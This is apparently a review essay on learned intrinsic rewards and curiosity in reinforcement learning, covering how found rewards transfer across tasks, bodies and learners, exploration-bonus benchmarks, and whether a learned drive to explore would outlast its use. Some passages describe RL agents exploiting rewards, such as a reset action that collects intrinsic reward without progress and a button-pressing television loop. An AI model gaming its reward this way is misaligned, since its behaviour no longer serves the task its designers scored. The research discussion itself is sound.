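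A direct test could use a reward network with a memory of the whole lifetime and many objects that each take several attempts to master. In one set of lifetimes, every object would be equally likely to return, while in the other, a few would return often. The model predicts that the network will learn to give the largest rewards for new objects in the first set and for half-familiar ones in the second.

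## Do found rewards work in new environments, bodies and learners?

If the best drive depends on the environment and the learner, a reward found in one setting may be useless or harmful in another. Running an outer loop to find it would then hardly be worth the computation.

Researchers who report that a reward transfers can mean quite different things:

| What changes | What stays the same | Who tested it |
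|---|---|---|
| Random seeds and layouts | Kind of task, body and learner | Metoyer; Pappalardo and colleagues |
| The task | Observations, actions and learner | Metoyer; Pappalardo and colleagues |
| The available actions or their effects | Task and learner | Zheng and colleagues; Metoyer |
| The learning algorithm | Task, observations and actions | Zheng and colleagues |
| The form of observations and actions | Learner and the code of the reward | Alet and colleagues |

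Tests with new environments, bodies and learners can't be ranked from easy to hard. Zheng and colleagues' learned reward can train a kind of learner that wasn't used in the reward's own training, but they don't report testing it in a room with a different layout.

### New seeds and layouts

The mildest change is to rerun the same task with new random seeds or with objects in new places, but even this can alter the conclusions. In Metoyer's search, the finalists from CMA-ES scored higher than those from random search on the original seeds but lower on new ones.

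Pappalardo and colleagues got a more reassuring result with a simulated robot arm. Their learned reward worked as well in new positions as in the training positions. They trained ten new agents for each position and repeated the procedure with three separately trained reward networks, so luck with a few positions is unlikely to explain the result. But both sets of positions came from the same distribution, so the network only had to interpolate between positions it had seen.

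### New tasks in the same world

Pappalardo and colleagues also trained reward networks on ten kinds of task at once, including pushing a puck, opening a door and closing a drawer. They then tested the networks on five other kinds, such as pulling a lever. Every task used the same robot arm, with 39 numbers for observations and 4 for control.

Agents in the new kinds of task still improved on their random starting behaviour, but they succeeded considerably less often than agents in the training tasks. The learned advantage function, an alternative to a learned reward, had the same problem.

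It is hard to tell how much of this drop is a failure of transfer, because the five new tasks may simply be harder to learn in 4,000 steps. Pappalardo and colleagues compared learned rewards with extrinsic ones only on the single-task benchmarks, so we don't know whether the learned reward was still better than the alternatives here. Two of the new tasks, closing a door and opening a drawer, also reverse tasks the network was trained on. The only extrinsic reward the network received was a sparse signal for success or failure, so it may have kept rewarding the wrong movement until an agent happened to succeed.

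Metoyer tested transfer with a task called KeyCorridorS3R2. The agent has to open the door of a side room, fetch a key there, and use it to unlock another door with the target behind it. Metoyer trained new agents with the rewards selected on DoorKey and UnlockPickup, which each have one locked door, and changed nothing in the rewards. Each result comes from 20 agents:

| Reward added to the task's reward | Mean area under the learning curve | Agents that solved the task |
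|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004 | 0 of 20 |
| Novelty bonus, reset each episode | 0.064 | 0 of 20 |
| Random-search winner | 0.298 | 0 of 20 |
| CMA-ES winner | 0.457 | 4 of 20 |
| Hand-designed needs with hand-wired events | 0.768 | 20 of 20 |

The CMA-ES winner beat the first three alternatives in tests that Metoyer had registered before the search. Most of its agents reached the target some of the time but did not sustain the 90% success rate at the end of training that counted as solving the task. The advantage is less certain by that stricter measure, because a difference of 4 out of 20 versus 0 out of 20 has a p-value of 0.053.

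However, the most successful reward was the hand-designed one from Metoyer's earlier paper. For this task, Metoyer had restricted it to counting key pickups and the opening of the door that was locked at the start, while the searched rewards count every pickup and every door. On UnlockPickup, where the hand-designed reward also counts every pickup and every door, it did much worse than the CMA-ES winner. A person who knows the task can therefore still write a better reward for it than the search found using other tasks, but that reward needs rewriting for the next task.

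Metoyer suggests that the difference may come from whether the need for toggling refills. In the CMA-ES winner it never does, so the first door the agent opens uses up the reward. That is the locked door in DoorKey and UnlockPickup, but in the corridor it may be the unlocked door of a side room, and the agent then gets no reward for opening the locked door. In the hand-designed reward, the need keeps refilling until the locked door opens. Metoyer didn't test this explanation, and the two rewards also differ in the events they count, so the results can't separate the two causes.

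The same reasoning may explain why the CMA-ES winner transferred better than the random-search winner. When the only door is locked, the reward for opening it also encourages the agent to fetch the key. When the first door is unlocked, it no longer does, so the agent needs another reason to pick up the key. The CMA-ES winner rewards pickups, while the random-search winner gives almost nothing for them. This difference hardly mattered on the training tasks, which shows that two rewards can look equally good during selection but differ a lot in how well they transfer.

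All of this evidence comes from one held-out task. Metoyer considered four and kept those on which the better of two baselines, PPO alone or PPO with a novelty bonus, had a mean area between 0.05 and 0.85. Only KeyCorridorS3R2 qualified, with 0.053. A larger version of DoorKey had 0.045, so a slightly lower cutoff would have provided a second test. Metoyer applied the rule before the search began, so it wasn't biased towards the searched rewards.

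### Hand-designed bonuses have the same problem

Found rewards can be useful even if they transfer imperfectly, because bonuses designed by people also often do worse than hoped outside the environments that made them famous.

Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, compared several such bonuses by adding each one to the same agent, Rainbow, which learns by estimating the value of each action. They trained it for 200 million frames per game. They tuned every bonus on Montezuma's Revenge and kept the same settings for other Atari games. For comparison, they also trained the agent with ε-greedy exploration, which just takes an occasional random action.

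The bonuses clearly helped on Montezuma's Revenge. Rainbow with ε-greedy exploration did poorly, while agents with a bonus consistently reached 2,500 points and often more. The best bonus was a pseudo-count from 2016, at about 5,000 points, so the newer bonuses hadn't improved on it. But on five of the six other games known for difficult exploration, the bonuses did only about as well as ε-greedy, and on the sixth, Gravitar, ε-greedy beat them by a significant margin.

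They also tested games in which exploration is easy, such as Asterix, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The pseudo-count, which had helped so much in Montezuma's Revenge, did worse than ε-greedy on every one of these games except Seaquest. RND and ICM matched ε-greedy but never beat it. NoisyNets, which adds noise to the agent's network and leaves the reward unchanged, gave the most consistent results across all the games, although it did little for Montezuma's Revenge. A bonus changes the agent's objective, which does more harm than good when random actions are enough to find the points.

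*On Bonus Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2020), the full version of the study, suggests that recent gains on Montezuma's Revenge may come more from changes in the agent's architecture than from better exploration. The workshop results fit this, since each bonus did better with Rainbow than its inventors had reported with weaker agents.

The comparison is a little unfair to RND. Burda and colleagues developed it with PPO, trained for about ten times as long, and used other techniques that contributed to their scores, whereas Taïga and colleagues reused only the bonus. But the comparison is realistic, because anyone who reuses a bonus will probably have a different learner and budget.

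People who adjust a bonus until it works on Montezuma's Revenge are in effect running an outer loop with a single training environment. The resulting bonus suits that environment, as it would if a computer had run the search. Alet and colleagues cite this benchmark as part of their motivation for seeking more general bonuses.

Later work suggests a further complication, which is that a bonus may fail in a new environment because of how someone implemented it. Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *RLeXplore*, reimplemented eight hand-designed bonuses and compared the results with those in earlier papers. These are some of the success rates:

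| Environment and bonus | Earlier result | New implementation |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8 × 8, RND | 0% | 82% |
| DoorKey 8 × 8, ICM | 20% | 83% |
| DoorKey 16 × 16, RND | 0% | 60% |
| DoorKey 16 × 16, impact-driven exploration | 25% | 12% |
| Super Mario Bros., impact-driven exploration | 23% | 50% |

Because versions of the same bonus can differ this much, a single failure is weak evidence against the idea behind it. Wins over hand-designed bonuses call for the same caution. Metoyer's experiments, which include the 8 × 8 DoorKey task, compared the searched rewards with one simple novelty bonus at one fixed strength. A better version of that bonus might have narrowed the gap.

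Yuan and colleagues also point out that environments with a new layout in each episode need a novelty bonus that resets when the episode starts. A bonus that remembers the whole lifetime suits a fixed maze, where the agent doesn't need to search the same room again in later episodes. If the maze changes every episode, that bonus can fade because the corridors all look familiar, even though the agent hasn't explored the current maze. An outer loop that trains agents in only one of these settings doesn't select for rewards that also work in the other.

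### New actions

Zheng and colleagues trained their recurrent reward network only on agents with four moves in Random ABC, the small room with three objects of uncertain value. They then tested it there on new agents with different actions. In one test, they swapped left with right and up with down. In another, they added four diagonal moves. The new agents learned effectively from the network's rewards in both tests.

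They compared it with two methods that carry over a policy instead of a reward. One is RL², the recurrent policy that Norman and Clune also tested. The other, MAML, learns starting weights that let a policy adapt to a new task in a few gradient steps.

With the original actions, RL² did better than the learned reward because its policy had already learned to walk to an object. Agents trained with the learned reward reached about the level of RL² by the end of training, and they outperformed MAML.

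When Zheng and colleagues reversed the directions, RL² and MAML both did poorly. A policy that learned to reach an object on its left by choosing "left" now walks away from it. These policies couldn't be used when diagonal moves were added, because they have no outputs for the new actions.

A new agent starts with random weights, so it has just as much to learn when the directions are reversed. To pass that test, the learned reward only had to avoid depending on the names of the actions. Zheng and colleagues explain that it depends on changes in the agent's state and not on its actions. The history the network receives includes the actions, so it presumably learned to ignore them. RL² might also cope with reversed directions if its training included them, because a recurrent policy could learn to try out each action first. Zheng and colleagues don't report such a test. The diagonal moves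 are more convincing evidence, because they let agents take paths that no agent had taken while the network was learning.

In Metoyer's reset experiment, by contrast, learning collapsed once an action that used to do nothing emptied all four needs. The reset earned the agent intrinsic reward without bringing it any closer to the exit. A diagonal move gives the agent a new way to reach the objects, but it must still reach the right object to earn both the learned reward and the extrinsic one. So a reward can keep working when new actions give the agent new ways to do what the task requires, but not when they let it collect the reward without doing so.

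### New learning algorithms

The learned reward also helped Q-learning agents, although Zheng and colleagues had trained the reward network only with policy-gradient agents. RL² and MAML offer no obvious way to switch learning algorithms like this, because they pass on a policy made for a particular kind of update.

This is somewhat surprising, because the best reward can depend on the learner. The bonus in the ten-box example helped the greedy learner but would not help the planner. Policy-gradient and Q-learning agents may be similar enough for the same reward to help both. Neither can remember from one episode to the next how much reward an object gave, except through what it has learned, so both benefit from a reward function that keeps this information between episodes.

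Some of the other learned drives may be more specific to the learner. In Non-stationary ABC, a penalty that made agents less certain before a swap helped because policy-gradient agents learn slowly when they are nearly certain. A Q-learner's updates don't shrink like this, so the same penalty might only reduce the reward it earns. Zheng and colleagues tested Q-learners only in Random ABC.

Alet and colleagues used PPO both to select programs in their search and to test them, so their results don't show whether FAST or the cycle-consistency program would help any other learner.

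### New observations and bodies

Alet and colleagues ran the most ambitious transfer tests. They tried the best 2,000 programs from their image-based grid world in lunar lander and acrobot, where the agent observes a short list of numbers and has an actual task. Lifetimes were 37,500 steps in lunar lander and 50,000 in acrobot, compared with 2,500 in the grid world.

Programs that did better in the grid world generally did better in both new environments. Alet and colleagues describe the correlation as good but give no coefficient. They add that 400 was the lowest grid-world score that was clearly better than chance, and that more than 90% of the programs that scored above it also did well in each of the new environments.

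The 90% is encouraging, but it may not represent many separate successes. The 16 best programs were all variants of two, and if the other high scorers were similarly alike, only a few distinct ideas transferred.

Each program also had only two trials per environment. In acrobot, average scores formed a good cluster and a bad one, with many programs in between, at around −300. Alet and colleagues attribute these middle scores to averaging two trials. Presumably one trial went well and the other badly, so the same program could succeed or fail depending on the random seed.

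Acrobot is the cleaner of the two tests because all these agents used a reward combiner found in a search on lunar lander.

Finally, they moved to two simulated robots, the ant and the hopper. Here actions are continuous numbers, and a lifetime lasts 500,000 steps. They compared the 16 best programs from the grid world with three published bonuses (RND, disagreement and inverse-dynamics curiosity) and with four deliberately weak ones, which paid a constant 0, 1 or −1, or random noise. The table gives intervals for the mean reward per episode over the whole of training:

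| Bonus | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Weak baselines | −95.3 to −39.9 | 318.5 to 525.0 |
| Programs found by search | +67.5 to +80.0 | 589.2 to 650.6 |
| Published bonuses | +67.4 to +98.8 | 627.7 to 692.6 |

The found programs clearly beat the weak baselines on both robots. Alet and colleagues call them statistically equivalent to the published, human-designed bonuses, which slightly overstates the evidence. The intervals extend only one standard deviation to each side, and with two trials per algorithm, the figures for the published bonuses come from six runs. The published bonuses also have somewhat higher interval midpoints on both robots. The data are compatible with no difference, but also with a modest advantage for the published bonuses.

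Pooling the programs also hides how each one did, so the table can't tell us whether FAST or the cycle-consistency program transferred better.

A more important gap is that none of the baselines is ordinary PPO. All runs used the combiner, including those with a bonus of 0, for which its formula reduces to (t/T) · r. Agents in those runs received none of the task's reward at the start of their lives and the full amount only at the end. The results therefore show that a found program is better than a meaningless signal in the same combiner, but not that it is better than leaving the task's reward unchanged. The second comparison is the harder one for any exploration bonus when robots earn reward simply by moving forward, because they don't have to search for it. The 2024 reimplementation compared the programs with plain PPO, but its results were inconclusive.

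### What makes a reward portable

The programs could transfer to ant and hopper because they are short and have typed inputs. A program with at most seven operations is too small to store the layout of a grid world, and the types let the computer rebuild the program's networks for each new body.

By contrast, the weights of Zheng and colleagues' reward network encode a good deal of knowledge, such as that object B is never worth visiting. This makes the reward much more efficient than a general bonus in the right environment, but it would steer agents away from B in a room where B might hold the prize. FAST encodes nothing about objects, so it can neither make this mistake nor spare an agent a pointless visit. Alet and colleagues suggest that where observations and actions stay the same, a search could pass on learned weights along with the program and get the benefits of both.

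Another way to make a learned signal portable is to exclude the agent's observations from its inputs. Kirsch and colleagues did this in 2019 with a learned loss function, which replaces the usual formula for updating a policy. It worked across the lunar lander, hopper and half-cheetah robots. Alet and colleagues object that information about states is critical for efficient exploration, since a signal computed without the state can't distinguish new places from familiar ones.

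Rewarding outcomes instead of actions also helps. A reward for reaching object A stays correct when the agent gets new legs or a reversed joystick, because only the way of getting there has changed. But this works only as long as the same outcome still leads to success. In KeyCorridorS3R2, the agent still had to open a door, but the first door it opened was no longer necessarily the one that mattered.

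Even when a bonus rewards the right things, its size may be wrong for the new environment. Suppose all rewards in the ten-box example were ten times as large, so that the known option gave 4 and the prize 10. The bonus of 0.5 would then be too small to make the greedy learner open any box, and the learner would earn 80 over 20 pulls instead of an average of 155. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same problem with hand-designed bonuses, where performance is highly sensitive to the bonus's weight, and different environments and phases of training favour quite different weights.

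The combiner of Alet and colleagues adjusts this weight over a lifetime, but it doesn't solve the problem of scale, because its formula compares the bonus with the number 1 whatever the size of the task's rewards. FAST's bonus is a distance between predicted actions, so its typical size depends on the body. A robot with many joints has more action values that can differ than one with few, so the same combiner may leave it more curious at the end of its life only because it has more joints.

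Selecting rewards on several environments at once might favour those that avoid such problems. Alet and colleagues describe a simple way to do this by standardising the scores within each environment and picking the programs with the best average. They didn't need it to get their results, since selecting on a single grid world worked surprisingly well. A program that does very well in four environments can also have a good average even if it ruins learning in a fifth, so anyone who wants a bonus that is safe to reuse would also have to check its worst score.

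## From small experiments to general agents

Several outer loops have selected or produced curiosity in small worlds. It is tempting to conclude that a general agent, one that can handle almost any task, would also end up curious if an outer loop helped to make it. This conclusion rests on four claims:

1. Outer loops that train agents in varied environments with rare rewards favour reward functions that make the agents explore.
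2. These reward functions express general curiosity, which also works in unfamiliar environments, and don't just pay for events that mattered in the training worlds.
3. People will build general agents with outer loops that shape a separate reward function.
4. The finished agent keeps the drive and explores for its own sake, even where this doesn't help with anything the outer loop scored.

All four claims have to be true, so moderate doubts about each one compound. Someone who gives each claim a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together a 24% chance. But general agents could still be curious even if one of the claims is false, for instance because a designer wrote a bonus into their training.

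### When exploring is worth selecting

The first claim generalizes Alet and colleagues' hypothesis about why curiosity evolved. In the experiments that support it, such as Singh and colleagues' worm world, exploring increased the extrinsic reward, but variety and rare rewards don't guarantee that it will.

In the ten-box example, a bonus for opening boxes raises the average total over 20 pulls from 8 to 15.5. With a hundred boxes and one prize, the same bonus lowers the average from 8 to 2.1. The bonus therefore adds 7.5 in ten-box worlds and subtracts 5.9 in hundred-box worlds. If an outer loop trains on a mixture of the two and must use one bonus for all of them, it should keep this one only if at least 44% of the worlds have ten boxes.

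Larger training sets are mixtures too. The outer loop in Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), which discovers a whole learning algorithm, was first trained on Atari57, a standard set of 57 games. Only seven are the hard-exploration games of Taïga and colleagues, who found that bonuses rarely helped even there. An outer loop that averages over all 57 games might well leave bonuses out.

Rare rewards can also leave the outer loop without a signal. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) repeats Stanley and Lehman's example that nobody could breed intelligence from bacteria by selecting those that do best on IQ tests, because they would all score the same. A score can also be deceptive, meaning that improving it step by step leads to a dead end. Norman and Clune used levers to show how this can happen to exploration. As a remedy, Clune proposes generating training environments in an order that suits what the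 agent can already do.

The first claim is therefore plausible for training worlds where some agents succeed from the start, discoveries are valuable, and agents have time left to use them.

### General curiosity or payment for familiar events

The outer loop evaluates a reward only in the training worlds. If they all have a locked door, a reward for opening doors is more efficient than a reward for novelty, even if novelty would be more useful in other worlds. General curiosity has an advantage only if the training worlds have little in common.

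Experiments on other learned parts of reinforcement learning suggest that short formulas tend to be more general than flexible networks, which tend to fit their training environments. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of learning such parts. For the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the agent's weights, they compared a recurrent neural network with code written by a language model. An evolutionary outer loop had trained the network on small versions of Atari games, while the language model had started from Adam, a standard hand-designed optimiser. The network did well on its training games but had overfitted to them. The language model's best program was almost the same as Adam and did better in new environments.

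Goldie and colleagues saw the same pattern with a formula that limits how far PPO moves the policy in one update. The language model's version did worse than the evolved network in the training environments and better elsewhere. However, they learned each algorithm only once, and the language model's optimisers benefited from a learning rate tuned for each environment.

A neural network can also become general if its training is varied enough. The learning rule of Oh and colleagues was trained only on Atari games, but it also worked on two other collections of games, ProcGen and DMLab-30. Its performance rose with the number, diversity and complexity of its training environments.

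It is hard to say how much variety this takes. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied the question in a 9 × 9 grid where any cell can border any other, which allows 81! layouts, and where each cell can have any reward. They trained a policy with memory to find the best cell within six attempts. Training on more layouts or more reward assignments improved its performance on new tasks, but it needed a diverse mixture of both to do about as well on new tasks as on the training tasks. Grigsby and colleagues point out that new environments are becoming easier to generate, while reward functions remain hard to design in large numbers.

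None of these studies involved learning a reward function, so they are indirect evidence about drives. They suggest that general curiosity is achievable but would require a deliberately broad training set or a restricted programming language like the one Alet and colleagues used.

Even ideal curiosity depends on what the agent expects. Elmoznino and colleagues define information gain relative to a distribution of possible environments, so an observation that can't distinguish between those environments yields no gain. An agent that has learned that walls are solid in every possible world expects to learn nothing from pushing against one, and would have no reason to look for a hidden door in a new world that had one.

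### Clune's case for learned agents

Clune makes the strongest case that outer loops will produce general agents. He contrasts this strategy with a manual one, in which researchers discover all the building blocks of intelligence and then assemble them. His partial list of candidate blocks has dozens of entries, including intelligent exploration through intrinsic motivation. Assembling the blocks would be very hard, because a version of one block that works well with some blocks can fail with others, and a machine made of hundreds of interacting black boxes is difficult to debug.

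The alternative is an AI-generating algorithm, which learns as much of this as possible by itself. It would learn the agent's network architecture, learning algorithm, and training environments.

One argument for this comes from the history of machine learning. In computer vision, researchers first wrote whole systems by hand, then designed features such as edge detectors and let a program learn how to combine them. Since about 2012, networks have learned the features as well, and they perform better and suit more tasks. Clune expects that learning algorithms will likewise be learned instead of designed by hand. He also points to evolution, a simple process that produced human intelligence, as proof that this approach can work, though it took an enormous amount of computation.

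He is quite uncertain about this view. He thinks the automatic route is more likely to reach general intelligence first, though either route could. He also thinks hand-built systems will probably perform better in the near and middle term.

Evolution is the more helpful argument for an outer loop that shapes rewards, because animals have built-in drives and relearn most of their behaviour in each lifetime. But engineers can copy a trained network's weights to the next agent, whereas an animal's genes don't carry what its brain has learned. If the copied policy already explores well, there is less need for a reward that trains each new agent to explore.

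The history of computer vision gives less support to the idea that exploration will keep a separate reward. Vision networks still learn to detect edges, but the detectors are now patterns in the weights instead of a separate module. Exploration could likewise become a skill learned in a network's weights, with no reward function to inspect or remove.

An outer loop also needs a score. Lehman (2025), commenting in *Nature* on the work of Oh and colleagues, points out that designing robust reward functions for complex real-world tasks is an unsolved problem that current meta-learning cannot address. Clune sees a similar problem with scoring general intelligence directly, since there is no agreed way to define or measure it. The experiments with learned rewards avoided this difficulty because their scores were simple counts of worms or visits to a goal.

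### Exploration without a separate reward

A competing approach trains a recurrent policy, as in RL². The outer loop sets the policy's weights, which stay fixed during a lifetime, so all learning in that lifetime takes place in the network's memory. Clune cites results in which such networks learned to explore, exploit, and balance the two on simple tasks. The language models that Rentschler and Roberts trained work similarly, using a record of earlier attempts as their memory.

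Another approach is to learn the update rule that turns an agent's experience into changes in its weights. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) introduced an early example, the learned policy gradient (LPG), which learns both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from those predictions. Goldie and colleagues list LPG's inputs, which include the reward, the probability of the chosen action, and the agent's predictions for the current and next state, but not the states themselves. LPG can therefore tell a new place from a familiar one only if the agent's predictions differ there, so it is an unpromising way to find a novelty bonus.

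The 2025 rule by Oh and colleagues is a neural network that defines the agent's loss, the quantity that gradient descent reduces. It too uses the agent's predictions and rewards. Some of these predictions have no meaning at first, but Oh and colleagues found that after training they carried information about large upcoming rewards and about how random the policy would soon be. A policy's randomness is related to exploration, but predicting it is different from rewarding it. The researchers' summary of their results mentions no exploration bonus.

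OPEN, one of the learned optimisers that Goldie and colleagues compared, encourages exploration by adding a little randomness to the weight updates. This changes the agent's behaviour without giving it any extra reward.

These routes place exploration in different parts of the agent:

| Source of exploration | What the outer loop adjusts | Is there a separate reward for exploring? |
|---|---|---|
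| Learned reward or curiosity program | The reward function | Yes |
| Policy with a memory | The policy's weights | No |
| Learned update rule | The agent's loss | No, though the loss could contain something similar |
| Learned optimiser with noise | The rule for changing weights | No |
| Hand-designed bonus | Nothing, or only the bonus's weight | Yes |

Lehman doubts that meta-gradients will produce endless innovation, because they improve an algorithm in small steps within a space that people defined. He thinks the current consensus favours language models that write new algorithms as code. This could bring exploration bonuses back, since a language model can write one whenever it seems useful. The update rules that Sygkounas and colleagues evolve with language models may include extra networks that train alongside the policy, so a rule could contain something like the predictor in random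 network distillation. It would be hard to say whether an agent trained with such a rule has a separate drive or just an unusual loss.

### Curiosity for agents that learn from context

Designers can also skip the search for a reward and train a policy on a definition of curiosity. Elmoznino and colleagues try this with a sequence model that learns from context, so its predictions improve as it reads more of an episode while its weights stay fixed. They train this model to predict what happens in many environments, then freeze it and use its predictions to reward a second network, the exploration policy. The policy receives no task reward and should learn to explore any new environment of the same general kind.

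Because no such reward can estimate information gain without bias in general environments, they use a practical substitute. It measures how much an observation helps with predicting the rest of the episode:

reward for s = sum over later observations of [ log p(observation, given everything before it) − log p(observation, given the same history with s hidden) ].

On average, this comes to

information gain + carry-over − unused information.

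Unused information is what s reveals about the environment's rules that the rest of the episode doesn't reflect. It vanishes in long episodes. Carry-over is how much s helps predict the very next observation for reasons unrelated to the rules, and it remains even in long episodes.

The reward gives an agent nothing for watching a television that shows a new random picture at every step, but the agent can earn reward forever from one that changes only when it presses a button. Suppose each press picks one of eight channels at random, and the picture stays until the next press. An agent that knows this learns nothing about the rules from another press. But seeing the new picture lets it predict the next step's picture perfectly, when it would otherwise have had a one in eight chance. It therefore earns log₂ 8 = 3 bits each time it presses the button and then watches for a step.

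The carry-over disappears in problems where each action's result depends only on the action and the environment's hidden rules, such as choosing a series of separate experiments. Elmoznino and colleagues proved that in these problems their reward approaches the true information gain as episodes get longer. They report that policies trained with this reward explored optimally in controlled tests.

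Grigsby and colleagues combine a trained policy with hand-designed bonuses. Their agent has several attempts at each new task and receives a bonus for states it hasn't visited during those attempts, plus another for observations that its model of the current environment predicts badly. The bonus for new states fades over the attempts and resets for the next task, so the policy learns a way of exploring that it can use on every new task. A bonus like random network distillation fades over all of training, so the incentive to explore may be gone by test time. Grigsby and colleagues also vary the bonus's weight during training so that they can choose how much the agent explores at test time.

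Published methods for training language models as agents mostly rely on other means, such as Jiang and colleagues' lifetime objective or Cheng and colleagues' combination of success and step-quality measures. Much less is public about how the strongest commercial models are trained. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of its new model, credits years of research in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, which leaves open whether any of the rewards were for exploration.

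### What ARC-AGI-3 measures

That model's results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, are the best current evidence of how well a general-purpose agent can explore. The agent gets no instructions and has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and plan effective actions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*).

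According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, software that connects a model to the games and lets it carry forward notes of its choice. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol was tested with the Standard harness, so its score should be compared with Astra's 62.7%.

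The harness made a surprisingly large difference. With the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7%, 34 points more than it scored with the Standard harness at maximum reasoning. Exploration does little for an agent that loses track of what it found, which is also why memory mattered so much in Zheng and colleagues' experiments.

ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, and that it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules. In OpenAI's announcement, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation describes a large improvement in exploring unfamiliar environments and learning them efficiently.

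These results show that Astra can explore when a task requires it, but not that it has a drive to explore. Astra might explore only because the information is worth having, like the planner in the ten-box example. If anything, its low number of actions fits this explanation better than a strong drive for novelty, which would tempt an agent to keep looking around after it had understood the game. But it also fits a drive that switches off at that point. We can't distinguish these explanations from the scores alone, and without details of Astra's training we can't tell whether a reward for exploring played any part.

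### An outer loop around a large model

Running today's agents costs far more than training the agents in most of these experiments. Metoyer's 1,560 training runs cost about $22 in total. One evaluation of Astra with the Standard harness cost about $26,000, nearly 1,200 times as much, excluding the cost of training the model.

Searching for reward functions multiplies the compute needed for training. Each of Metoyer's two search methods trained 720 agents before retesting the finalists. Developers of a large model could hardly repeat its training hundreds of times to compare reward functions. Other outer loops also quickly come to need a lot of compute. One ten-generation run by Sygkounas and colleagues took about 1,200 GPU-hours on tasks such as balancing a pole, and Goldie and colleagues note that some meta-learning experiments need thousands of TPU-months (a TPU is a chip specialised for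 neural networks).

A realistic outer loop would therefore search with small agents and short lifetimes, then use the result for a larger agent. The evidence on whether this works is mixed. The learning rule of Oh and colleagues could train agents with many more parameters and much more data than the agents used to discover it. But in the longer lifetimes of the 2024 reimplementation, the bonus from FAST grew when it should have shrunk.

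It is also unclear what would count as a lifetime for a language model. In the experiments of Alet and colleagues, each lifetime lasted 2,500 to 500,000 steps and started from random weights, whereas a language model has already learned from text when its reinforcement learning starts. If its whole training counts as one lifetime, an outer loop that learns its reward would have to repeat that training many times. If a lifetime is one session, such as playing an unfamiliar game, the model learns during the session by reading the record of what it has done so far, and reinforcement learning is the outer loop. Because that outer loop changes the policy's weights, this is the recurrent-policy approach again, which needs no separate learned reward for exploring.

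### Would the drive outlast its use?

A reward function normally affects an agent only while the agent is learning. Once developers stop updating the weights, the agent keeps the behaviour it has learned, whether or not anything still computes the reward. We then need to ask what the agent has come to value.

Suppose a learner keeps a single estimate of the value of opening any new box. The estimate has settled at 1 because each box used to bring a bonus of 1, and the known option is worth 0.4. Now the bonus ends and all remaining boxes are empty. If the learner moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result, it opens nine more boxes before it returns to the known option. If it has stopped learning, it keeps opening boxes until none are left.

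The essay *Reward Function Design* discusses such gaps between a reward and an agent's learned values. For example, many people avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though taking it would be rewarding, so learned values can oppose the reward as well as outlast it. The essay also suggests that people learn compassion when others are present and don't unlearn it when they are alone, because the brain stops updating that part of its values then. A learned taste for exploring could survive in the same way if it stopped updating in situations where exploring is useless. But this is a theory about the brain, and nobody has tested it for curiosity in artificial agents.

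In some of the experiments, curiosity fades by design or by training. The combiner of Alet and colleagues reduces a small bonus over the agent's lifetime, and the learned reward of Zheng and colleagues stopped encouraging exploration once the agent had found the goal. When an outer loop scores the whole lifetime, this fading can improve the score, because needless exploration reduces extrinsic reward.

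But it can remove only needless exploration that occurs during training. If every training lifetime ends soon after the agent finds the goal, a reward that would keep encouraging exploration for another million steps scores as well as one that stops. For the same reason, selection failed to protect Metoyer's agents from the reset. A drive is therefore most likely to persist after it stops being useful in agents that work for much longer than those in training, or in worlds with less left to discover.

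Grigsby and colleagues renew the bonus for new states with each task, so their agent might explore every task thoroughly even when it doesn't need to. They can turn down its exploration at test time, but they couldn't do this with an agent that had learned to explore under a single fixed weight on the bonus.

One could test whether an agent explores for its own sake by giving it a task it has already mastered and access to an unexplored room, with a small penalty for entering. An agent that explores only to improve its score should stay out, while one with a lasting drive to explore would enter anyway. The agent would have to know that nothing inside the room can affect its score, since otherwise entering could be a sensible precaution.
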